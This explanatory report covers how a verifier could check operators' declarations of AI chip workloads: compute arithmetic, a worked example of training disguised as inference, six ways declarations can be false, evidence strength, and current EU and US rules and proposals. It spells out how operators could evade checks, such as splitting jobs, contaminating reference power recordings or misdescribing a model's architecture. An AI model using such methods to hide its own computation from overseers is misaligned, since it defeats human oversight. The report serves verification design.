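# Checking declared AI workloads against what the hardware ran

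## What a workload declaration says and how it can be false

A workload declaration lists the jobs that a set of AI chips ran, with the time, size, type and purpose of each. Some proposals call it a manifest. The operator, who runs the chips and makes the declaration, is usually a company with its own data centre. The verifier, who checks the declaration, may be a regulator, an auditor, a cloud provider or a foreign government. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) starts from a verifier who does not trust the declaration and has to establish that the chips do the declared work and nothing else.

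Proposals for governing AI through computing power need workload declarations because outsiders can count a data centre's buildings, watch its power supply and trace shipments of chips, but only the operator knows at first hand which programs the chips ran. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats externally checkable claims about the use of computing resources as a precondition for any rule on large-scale AI. It argues that without such claims, each party suspects its competitors of cheating and has a reason to race ahead.

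### What the chips do

An AI chip performs many simple calculations at once, mostly multiplications and additions. Each such calculation on numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second; Lockwood, in *peak flops*, calculates 989 trillion from the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed. Real jobs reach only a fraction of the peak, called the utilisation, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other.

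A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and training sets their values. The developer splits a large body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and feeds them to the chips in batches. In the forward pass, the chips run the tokens through the weights, layer by layer, to predict the next token. The program then measures the error by comparing the prediction with the actual next token. In the backward pass, the chips work back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the error. The weight update then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times over weeks or months.

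Inference is the use of a trained model. The weights stay fixed, and the chips run only forward passes, one after another, to produce an answer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide from the makers of the JAX machine-learning library, puts the forward pass at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the backward pass at another 4. Training therefore takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats the extra arithmetic as a physical constraint on disguising training, because it uses energy whatever the operator calls the job.

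Both activities run on the same chips, and so do climate models and graphics. The presence of 10,000 AI chips is therefore weak evidence of how they are used.

### Why rules count computation

Computation has become a way to regulate AI mainly because the alternatives are worse. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A government can withhold chips more easily than data or algorithms, which spread by copying. Operations are easy to count, and a handful of companies control the key steps in making the chips. More training computation has also generally produced more capable models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) adds that a cloud provider can measure how much computation a customer used without looking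 at the customer's model or data.

The operation count remains a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that training thresholds are useful only if advanced models still require large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold stay harmless. If either condition fails, even an honest declaration does not give the verifier the information that matters. Still, wherever a government sets the threshold, it needs to know whether the reported figure is true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that without visibility into workloads, nobody can verify or enforce a threshold or a reporting duty.

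Another limit is that counting operations, however accurately, does not show what a model is being trained for. Shavit (2023) points out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime require the same hardware and differ at most in code and data.

### A sample declaration

A hypothetical data centre has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. A verifier observes it for the 30 days of June. The jobs run at 40% utilisation, so the site performs 4×10^18 FLOP per second. The operator declares two jobs.

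| Field | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | all 10,000 | all 10,000 |
| Start and end | 1 June, 00:00, to 18 June, 08:40 | 18 June, 08:40, to 30 June, 24:00 |
| Model | new language model, 100 billion parameters, 10 trillion training tokens | the model from job A |
| Computation | 6×10^24 FLOP | 4.4×10^24 FLOP |
| Kind | training | inference |
| Purpose | general-purpose assistant | answering customers' requests |
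| Risk category | below the threshold for extra duties | ordinary commercial use |

The figures for job A hang together. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens come to 6×10^24 FLOP. At 4×10^18 FLOP per second, that takes 1.5 million seconds, or about 17.4 days. Job B fills the other 12.6 days. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, its 4.4×10^24 FLOP would be enough to process some 22 trillion tokens for customers. (Real inference often runs at a different utilisation from training; the example keeps 40% throughout for simplicity.)

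Suppose the operator never switched to serving customers and kept training the same model until the end of the month. The model would have trained on about 7 trillion more tokens, bringing its training compute to about 1.04×10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, while the declared 6×10^24 is well below it.

Job B is hard for a verifier to catch because much of its entry would still be correct. The chips, the hours and the number of operations are all as declared. Together, the two jobs account for exactly what the site could have done in a month at that utilisation, so adding up the totals reveals no gap. The word "inference" is false, and the entries for purpose and risk follow from it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) treats the same problem as a statistical test of whether the facility is running its declared workload or has replaced inference with a training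 run.

A declaration fit for a serious agreement would hold far more than seven lines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, includes model weights, training and usage data, training code, intermediate results and information on hardware utilisation. Because these are among an AI company's most valuable secrets, the paper proposes that operators declare them through technology that lets a verifier test the material without taking possession of it. One example is a small computing cluster whose security both sides can confirm and which releases little more than a verdict.

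### Six ways of being false

A declaration can depart from what the hardware ran in six ways:

- Wrong amount: the operator reports fewer operations than the chips performed. Job A might appear as 4×10^24 FLOP, with the difference put down to poor utilisation.
- Wrong kind: the operator gives the job a label from another category, such as inference or scientific computing for what was training. The false version of job B belongs here.
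- Wrong model or data: training did take place, at the declared size, but on another model or with other data. A run declared as ordinary text might include biological sequences that the rules prohibit.
- Wrong purpose or risk category: the technical entries are accurate and the stated use is untrue. The assistant from job A might go to a military customer.
- Omitted work: a job is missing from the declaration altogether. It may have run on chips that the operator listed as idle, or in a data centre that the verifier has never heard of.
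- Split work: one job appears as several, each below a reporting threshold, spread over separate runs, accounts or companies. The usual name for this is structuring.

The categories overlap in practice. If job B was training, its declared kind is wrong, and so is the training compute declared for the model, because part of that compute is listed under a different kind of work. An operator could also defend this by calling the jobs two separate projects, which would make it a case of splitting.

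A declaration can be false without any intent to deceive. An engineer may count operations by a different convention or log a job under the wrong project. The verifier has to find the discrepancy before asking how it came about.

### What full verification would have to establish

In Baker and colleagues' framework, adapted from the one used by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the verifier aims to confirm that the declared uses of large-scale computing are as described and comply with the rules, and that there are no large undeclared uses. The declaration therefore has to be both correct and complete. If the verifier can confirm all of this, every large use of computation is compliant, and the verifier can draw conclusions about what an operator did not do. Checking individual entries could not support such conclusions, however many were checked.

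For declared work, the verifier checks that the job took place as described, and then that the described job meets the rules' requirements. The second check is needed because an operator can break a rule with a truthful declaration, for instance by openly listing a deployment that lacked a required approval and hoping that nobody notices. For undeclared work, the verifier checks that known data centres have no unexplained use, and separately that no large data centres or scattered collections of chips have gone undetected.

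Wrong amount, wrong kind and wrong model or data fall under the first check on declared work, and omitted work falls under the two checks for completeness. A false purpose and a split job fit these checks less well. Baker and colleagues cover rules that can be expressed as measurable properties of models, data and code, and a purpose is often none of these. A split job can break a rule in total even when every entry is correct and every declaration is complete. Baker and colleagues note a version of this problem, in which a small violation among the declared uses and another among the undeclared uses could together make a large one. They propose a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the size that the overall rule is meant to catch.

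"Large-scale" here means the amount of computing that thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. The invented data centre uses 10,000 chips for one month, which is equivalent to about 3,300 such chips for three months, so it falls near the lower end of the scope. The scope deliberately excludes smaller jobs, partly because checking them would extend to ordinary people's computers.

An operator who wants to cheat will do it in the way the checks are least likely to catch, so the scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. An excellent method for recognising disguised training is of little use if the operator can move the training to a building the verifier doesn't know about.

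Some agreements could be verified with less information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three narrower goals: locating the chips, verifying that known chips are not engaged in a large training run, and verifying that the results of model tests are authentic. For the second goal, a verifier would not need to know what job B was if it could rule out a large training run.

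### How strong the evidence is

The weakest of the three kinds of evidence for a declaration is the self-report, in which the operator fills in the table and signs it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) notes that the oversight of frontier AI relies largely on such reports and that companies have growing incentives to obscure them.

The next type of report is backed by documents or logs that the operator controls, such as scheduling records, code repositories or internal power readings. These make lying harder and riskier. The operator of the hypothetical site would have to produce records of customer requests for job B that agree with its network logs and invoices, and people who falsify records risk prosecution in many countries. But the operator both writes the declaration and keeps the evidence, so with enough care it can make the two agree.

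The strongest kind of declaration is a report that the verifier checks against evidence the operator cannot forge. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes one source of such evidence. Devices on the cables between a data centre and the outside world would compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of all traffic as it passes. If the verifier later asks for the traffic behind a fingerprint, the operator has to produce the original data, since altered data would give a different fingerprint. So far this is a design and a feasibility estimate, and no device has been built.

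A reading may mislead a verifier even if the operator cannot tamper with it. In Kimpson's experiment, a probe the verifier controlled measured the current flowing into a single chip, and software compared it with earlier recordings of permitted work. When the recordings contained only permitted work, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained hidden training. But the recordings came from the operator's own chip, and when the operator contaminated them with training, the monitor could miss later hidden training and raise no alarm over the declared work. A verifier therefore has to check where both the readings and the reference recordings came from.

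Auditors have begun to draw similar distinctions for whole companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out four levels of assurance. The lowest is an audit that takes a few weeks and relies on the model's ordinary interface and limited non-public information. The highest is continuous verification that aims to detect active deception and reaches what the paper calls "treaty-grade" confidence.

### Who might be lying

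Evidence is stronger or weaker depending on who made the declaration. The three cases differ in how much of the machinery the declaring party controls.

When a customer rents chips from a cloud provider, the customer makes the declaration and the provider can act as verifier. The customer controls only the software it runs on the chips, while the provider controls the machines, their operating systems and the software that divides them among customers. Heim and colleagues assessed how easily a customer could falsify the records that providers already hold. Names, addresses and IP addresses are fairly easy to fake. A customer can alter power use and network traffic by changing its program, though this would probably slow the program down. Billing data, which give the type of hardware and the hours of use, are very hard or impossible for the customer to alter. A customer renting the invented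 site for June could hardly deny having had 10,000 chips for 30 days, but it could still lie about what it ran on them.

An operator also controls the machines. It chooses the system software, schedules the jobs and keeps the logs. It also produces the billing data, which are therefore weaker evidence against it than against a customer. Rahman and Tajdari's method relies on readings of power, temperature and memory use from the chips. They state that the hardware itself must prevent the operator from switching off, changing or faking these readings, and their results against operators hold only on that assumption. At the frontier, the operator case is more important than the customer case, because several leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do, so there may be no independent provider involved.

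A state that backs its operators is the hardest opponent. It can bring skilled specialists and unlimited physical access to the chips, and Shavit reports a general understanding among hardware-security researchers that protections built into a chip do not withstand this. He hopes that inspectors can catch such attacks afterward, since most damage the chip in ways they could find. A government can also compel several firms to contribute chips to one project, so that each firm's share looks unremarkable when a verifier audits it alone. It also controls the police and courts that a domestic regulator would turn to when a company's declaration proves false.

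Shavit assumes that all of these parties are what cryptographers call covert adversaries, which break the rule only if they can still appear to comply. This seems reasonable for companies under threat of penalties and for states that value an agreement. If so, a check that catches only some violations can still be useful, because a fair chance of exposure may be enough to deter them. If a government no longer minds being caught, a verifier can at best give the other parties early warning.

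## What developers must declare today, and what is proposed

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States attach duties to a model or its developer, usually once training has passed a set number of operations. Most of what the developer then hands over concerns safety. None of these laws requires an operator to file a job-by-job declaration like the one for the invented data centre. Fuller declarations exist only as proposals, several from the second half of 2026.

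### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and places heavier duties on developers of those with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51, EU AI Act*, the law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for these models, says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far.

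The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the procedure, requires a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. A provider can argue that its model, as an exception, poses no systemic risk despite meeting the threshold, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission also publishes a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

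If the operator of the invented site openly kept training for the whole of June, the run would pass 10^25 FLOP late on 29 June. The notification would be due by 13 July, or earlier if the operator had planned the longer run from the start. If the operator instead labelled job B as inference, the total would stay at 6×10^24 FLOP and no duty to notify would arise. The Commission would then receive no notification, so it would have no false one to examine.

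The Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission designate a model that nobody notified, once it becomes aware of it. Under *Article 90, EU AI Act*, a scientific panel can also send the Commission a reasoned alert that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, and the Commission can then use its investigative powers. But the panel has to describe the relevant facts, and neither article provides it with readings from data centres.

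Providers must also keep technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must include the computation used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. This is the closest current duty to a workload declaration. For job A, the file would list 6×10^24 FLOP and a little over 17 days. Job B would not appear, because the file describes how a model was made and omits any other work the chips did.

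The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and further information, evaluate a model, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand information seems broad enough to cover scheduling logs or power readings, but the Act doesn't require routinely comparing the declared computation with such records.

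In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, written for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) consider a check that estimates the computation in two ways, from the hardware and from the model's parameters, and compares the results. They also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters, which could bring undeclared runs to light as well. Another option they discuss is moving the notification forward to when a developer commits resources to pre-training, the long first phase of training, which would give an authority a figure to check while training was still under way.

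### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. At 40% utilisation, the invented site would need about 289 days to reach that threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model, regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report serious safety incidents. None of these documents has to state how many operations a run took, so each developer decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold.

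New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar pattern and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois's SB 315 introduces independent audits. Outside audits improve on a signed statement, but an auditor can examine a company's safety practices thoroughly without comparing a list of jobs with the chips' records.

A document written for a regulator can also differ from the one the company uses. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy. He takes this as a sign that developers will, if necessary, submit one document to satisfy the law and work from another. A verifier would want to know which document governs what the company does, though having two doesn't prove deception, since a legal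 filing and an internal policy serve different purposes.

Congress has similar measures before it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. The act would have developers send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and report critical incidents within 72 hours. These reports would again concern risk, and would not show how a developer had divided its chips between training and other work. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

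### The federal duty that lapsed

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which for a little over a year tied a federal reporting duty to the amount of computation used in training. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences, had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training activities, how they protected the model weights, and the results of safety tests.

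The order also required anyone with a computing cluster above a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second to report its existence, location and total computing power. The invented site peaks at 10^19, a tenth of that. A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The department could therefore have asked why a company with such a cluster had reported no large model for a year, but it could not have found the answer from the reports alone, because the order did not require the company to list what else it used the cluster for.

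In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau issued a final rule.

A separate proposal, from January 2024, would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. The department had not finalized this rule either when the order was revoked, and the reporting duty has never come into force.

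| Duty | Unit declared | Recipient | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification above 10^25 FLOP | model | European Commission | provider's own evidence; Commission can designate a model nobody notified |
| EU technical documentation | model | AI Office, on request | Commission can demand more information and evaluate the model |
| California SB 53 | developer and model | public; Office of Emergency Services | state can seek penalties; no routine check of computation |
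| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | developer and model | public; state authorities | state can seek penalties; no routine check of computation |
| Illinois SB 315 | developer | independent auditor | audit |
| Executive Order 14110, rescinded | model; cluster | Department of Commerce | no comparison of the two prescribed |
| Cloud providers' rule, never final | foreign customer's training run | Department of Commerce | provider verifies the customer's identity |

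Only the failed cloud rule comes close to requiring reports on individual jobs, and then only for one kind of job and one class of customer. Other rules require information about models, developers or, briefly, clusters. This is because the operation count serves as a first filter, as *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends, to pick out models for notification and then for closer study through tests and risk assessments. That filter needs only one number per model, but a rule limiting how much computing a company puts into a certain kind of work needs figures for all the work, including work that produces no new model.

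### Verified compute allocation disclosures

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that each frontier AI company regularly report how it divides its computing power among categories such as AI R&D, safety R&D and external inference (answering customers' requests). Third-party auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, proposes the reports as a first step towards "pacing", which means intervening to delay when AI systems reach a given level of capability. He wants frontier companies to start doing this. He would like the figures to be public but considers publication less necessary than verification.

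For June, the hypothetical operator would report about 58% AI R&D (job A) and 42% external inference (job B). In the version of the example where this declaration is false, AI R&D actually makes up 100%. If the rules capped AI R&D at 60%, the declared figure would be within the limit even though the site was far over it.

Auditors would have to verify that the computing they can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company has no hidden computing elsewhere, such as a second building full of chips. The false job B is a problem for the first check. Together, the two checks match Baker and colleagues' general requirement that declarations be correct and complete.

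Lifland argues more broadly that nearly all pacing proposals need this kind of verification, including those that don't mention computing power. He reasons that every proposal needs a way to restrict what goes into AI research. Even a rule that requires safeguards needs a consequence for a company without them, such as a pause on all training runs above a certain size. The company can evade any such restriction by misdescribing its work to the auditors or by doing the forbidden work on chips they don't monitor. Enforcing the restriction therefore requires accounting for all the chips.

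His example is a delay on internal deployment, where a company has to wait some weeks before using a new model in its own research. An auditor has to confirm that no internal job runs the model, which requires telling internal jobs from external ones. The auditor also has to check that the company doesn't bring in research done through its own public product or a competitor's. These checks fail if some chips are unaccounted for. Rules on monitoring have the same weakness, because a company could switch off the monitoring on hidden chips.

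Lifland also argues against relying only on delaying training runs. Researchers would keep improving algorithms during the delays, and the unused improvements would accumulate, creating what he calls a software overhang. Progress could then jump once a run was approved, and in the meantime others could steal the improvements. Slowing the research itself avoids this, but an auditor can verify that only by knowing how much computing goes into research.

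The argument is convincing for limits on inputs. It is less convincing where a breach would show in the finished product, for instance if a company released a model without a required test. Lifland exempts extreme measures such as shutting the chips off, and rates his confidence as medium. He shows that regulators would need the information, but not that they could get it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things that can be verified now or soon. That is easier to believe for the amount than for Lifland's categories, because answering a customer takes the same arithmetic as answering the company's own researcher, and a safety experiment can use the same code as an experiment to make a model more capable.

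Anthropic's IPO filing already gives investors a rough breakdown of its computing costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion, or about 27%, on serving customers. The outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. A large developer can therefore separate external inference from most other work well enough to report the split in a prospectus. But the figures are six-month cost totals, not records of individual jobs on chips, and they don't list safety research separately. Anthropic describes its computing as a single resource shared across all workloads and does not disclose how it decides the split.

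### Plan A and the Institute for Progress

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a much more ambitious scheme. It is a scenario running to 2040 in which the US and China regulate AI jointly without trusting each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's writing, describes how the two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit.

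The rules follow a chip from the factory onwards. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists them:

- Chip factories register with the government and accept inspections.
- Buyers do the same, and need permission to resell.
- Data centres that host the chips register, accept inspections and meet a high standard of protection against cyberattack.
- The chips eventually carry cryptographic software through which either government can halt their work.
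- Data centres that train AI enter basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, in a public database, and someone must be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

The last rule would in effect require verifiable workload declarations. The hypothetical operator would have to publish job A's size and be able to prove that job B ran inference code. The rules on factories, buyers and registration help make declarations complete, since they leave fewer places to run an undeclared job.

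The plan estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips from the size and power demand of large data centres and from chip companies' customer records. It calculates that a country secretly using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The technology to monitor the licensed sites is not finished, and the plan expects it to take one or two years. These are the plan's own estimates, and they assume that both governments cooperate. If investigators missed 10% of the chips rather than 1.5%, even a perfect check of the licensed sites would offer much less reassurance.

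Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in August 2026, are more cautious. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks and look for measures that would be worth having either way. One is to develop verification technology faster, so that parties who distrust each other could make an agreement later. If pacing did become necessary, they would set thresholds for dangerous automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research towards safety work or towards spreading existing AI. Without something like Lifland's categories, a regulator could hardly tell whether the company had done so.

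However, they want companies to voluntarily publish information on trends in AI research and its automation. They would limit legal mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

### What the laboratories offered in autumn 2026

Scientific American reported that when Anthropic floated a coordinated slowdown, it said leading laboratories would need a credible way to show that they had slowed. As a partial answer, its chief executive proposed on 12 September that each frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable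 and compares the evaluators to bank supervisors who work inside the banks. Anthropic committed to the proposal unilaterally, and OpenAI followed.

An evaluator with that access could read the scheduling system, ask an engineer what a job was for and notice when the answers conflict. This access goes well beyond the documents that current laws require. But the company owns the records and decides what the evaluator sees. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary on Anthropic's slowdown pledges, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz also thinks evaluators are not getting the full access the companies promised.

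On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits against full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors), and pacing. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. The authorities could also block the training of a model if its capabilities had outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait and has postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January.

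These claims are about what chips did not do, and Anthropic has published nothing that would let an outsider check them. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. It accepts that Anthropic probably delayed something, because the company's prospectus also mentioned the postponement and false statements there carry legal risk. Amodei's essay does not provide for anyone to log which jobs used the new model during the 14-day wait, or to publish such a log. Safety work is exempt from the wait, and the company decides what counts as safety work. Lifland's analysis of internal deployment delays applies almost word for word to this wait, and implies that verifying it would require an account of every internal job during the 14 days.

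According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time, called on other laboratories to do the same and proposed using it to pace progress. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower value means a better model. It has the advantage of tracking results regardless of the hardware used, without counting computation. But the developer selects the models and runs the test, and any model it doesn't disclose will be missing from the published figures.

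Such offers are hard to turn into common rules, for legal as well as political reasons. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that an agreement among competitors to slow development could count as a restriction of output under US antitrust law, so companies may need a government to organise it. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have so far met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

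### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Astral Codex Ten guesses, while admitting it does not know the figure, that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent. The price of computation falls by about 30% a year, which would soon offset that increase. The guess leaves out the auditors' time and any slowdown of the work itself. Tech Trenches worries that Amodei's legislation would weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A company with an $81 billion share offering can pay for tests, evaluators and waiting periods, but a laboratory still trying to reach the frontier would have the same expenses and a fraction of the money. Reporting the number of operations in a declaration would be cheap. Most of the expense lies in checking it, so a regulator could reduce the burden on smaller firms by checking only large sites.

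Secrecy is harder to deal with. Mowshowitz thinks evaluators' access fell short largely because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, which makes real access burdensome and annoying to provide. Fist and colleagues reply that most leading companies in the US and China probably know the industry's general technical metrics already, so publishing them would hardly alter the balance. They would still withhold some recent breakthroughs from the public and give particularly sensitive information only to the government. Their reply works for broad figures such as the share of computing spent on research, but a list of every job, with its size and timing, would show a competitor roughly what a laboratory was trying and which attempts it had abandoned. This is a reason to publish Lifland's categories but let only the auditor hold the job records that support them.

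Surveillance was one of the most common objections to Plan A, and several critics called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". In reply, Astral Codex Ten compares the rules to US regulation of addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and prove that they are secure, and most people who don't make or sell the drugs notice little of it. There are fewer chip factories than drug factories, and they belong to bigger companies, so regulating them should be less intrusive. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the drug rules burden doctors and patients with forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages.

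The comparison with drug inspection answers the fear that inspectors would turn to ordinary people's devices. An H100 costs about $40,000, so a cheaper laptop or phone does not contain one. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble unnoticed. The comparison is weaker for companies inside the regime. A drug inspector counts pills, whereas a workload verifier learns what a business is researching and for whom, and under Plan A a foreign government could also stop the machines. After 2030, Plan A would ban training new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and it accepts this as a real loss of freedom.

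The exemption for consumer devices might not last either. If their production were on course to reach about twice today's level, Plan A would limit it through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they could not train AI. At current growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s.

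## Checking the declared amount of computation

Developers usually calculate the number of operations in a training run rather than measure it. They can calculate it from the model they trained or from the chips they used. The two calculations need different records, so a verifier can do both and check whether they agree.

### From the model

For a standard language model, training compute is about 6 × parameters × training tokens, which gives job A's 6×10^24 FLOP. The forward pass uses 2 of the 6 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. The backward pass uses the other 4 because, for each layer, the program calculates both how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the previous layer's output.

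The number of tokens used to calculate training compute has to include every pass over the data. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) calculates the training compute of a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, using the total of about 10 trillion tokens. An operator that declared only the size of that data set would understate the computation by a factor of 164.

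A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so the formula counts only the parameters used for each token. If job A's model used 20 billion of its 100 billion parameters per token, its training would have taken 1.2×10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the declared amount. A verifier needs to see the architecture, because an operator could understate its computation by describing an ordinary model as a mixture of experts. A smaller correction applies when a developer freezes some parameters and trains the rest. Each frozen parameter takes about 4 FLOP per token, since the program doesn't have to calculate how to change it.

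The formula also omits the part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other, that grows with the length of the text. This usually makes little difference to the total. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben and colleagues' study for the Commission's research centre, gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP using the short formula and 4.06×10^25 using a detailed count. The two differ by only about 6%, although about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. According to the study, the detailed count is necessary from the start only for models trained mainly on such long texts.

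### From the hardware

The second estimate multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak rate and their utilisation. Job A's chips would have performed 1.5×10^25 FLOP in 17.4 days at 100% utilisation, and 6×10^24 FLOP at the declared 40%.

Utilisation is the least certain term in the estimate. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for training language models, which for job A means 3×10^24 to 9×10^24 FLOP. Reaching the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have required a utilisation of 67%, which is above that range, so a verifier who is sure of the chips, the hours and the peak rate can be fairly confident that job A stayed below the threshold. For a whole month of training, the same range gives 5.2×10^24 to 1.6×10^25 FLOP, so the estimate can't show whether the training crossed the threshold.

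An operator that declared job A as 4×10^24 FLOP would only have to claim 27% utilisation, which is unremarkable. The false mixture-of-experts description would be easier to notice, because 1.2×10^24 FLOP on those chips implies only 8% utilisation.

Comparing the two estimates works as a check only if the verifier obtains the utilisation figure independently, for example by timing a short stretch of the run. The usual measure, model FLOP utilisation, is the number of tokens processed per second divided by the most that the chips could process for a model of that size, so developers calculate it from the parameter and token counts. If the operator supplies this figure, the hardware formula reduces to the model formula, and the two estimates agree even if the token count is false.

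Erben and colleagues nevertheless recommend the hardware estimate as the main one for regulators. It is simple, covers whatever training technique the developer used and reveals less about the model. Where the developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can confirm how many it used and for how many hours. But a total for the chips does not show which operations went to which technique. If two programs share a chip, current tools cannot measure each program's utilisation separately.

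### What the Commission counts

The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, set out what providers should count towards the 10^25 threshold. They do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The general rule is to include all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, and in any case every operation that goes directly into updating its parameters. Providers need not count:

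- recomputing intermediate results to save memory
- tests that only diagnose the model, such as evaluations
- research that improves the model only through what people learn from it, such as experiments that lead to a more efficient training method
- training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers during training
- training the parent model in distillation, where a developer trains one model to imitate another
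- generating synthetic data (training data produced by a model) that is publicly accessible

Providers may use either formula or any other method, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. They should document their assumptions and count all operations equally, whatever the number format. In a notification, they must give the amount to two significant figures and describe how they estimated it.

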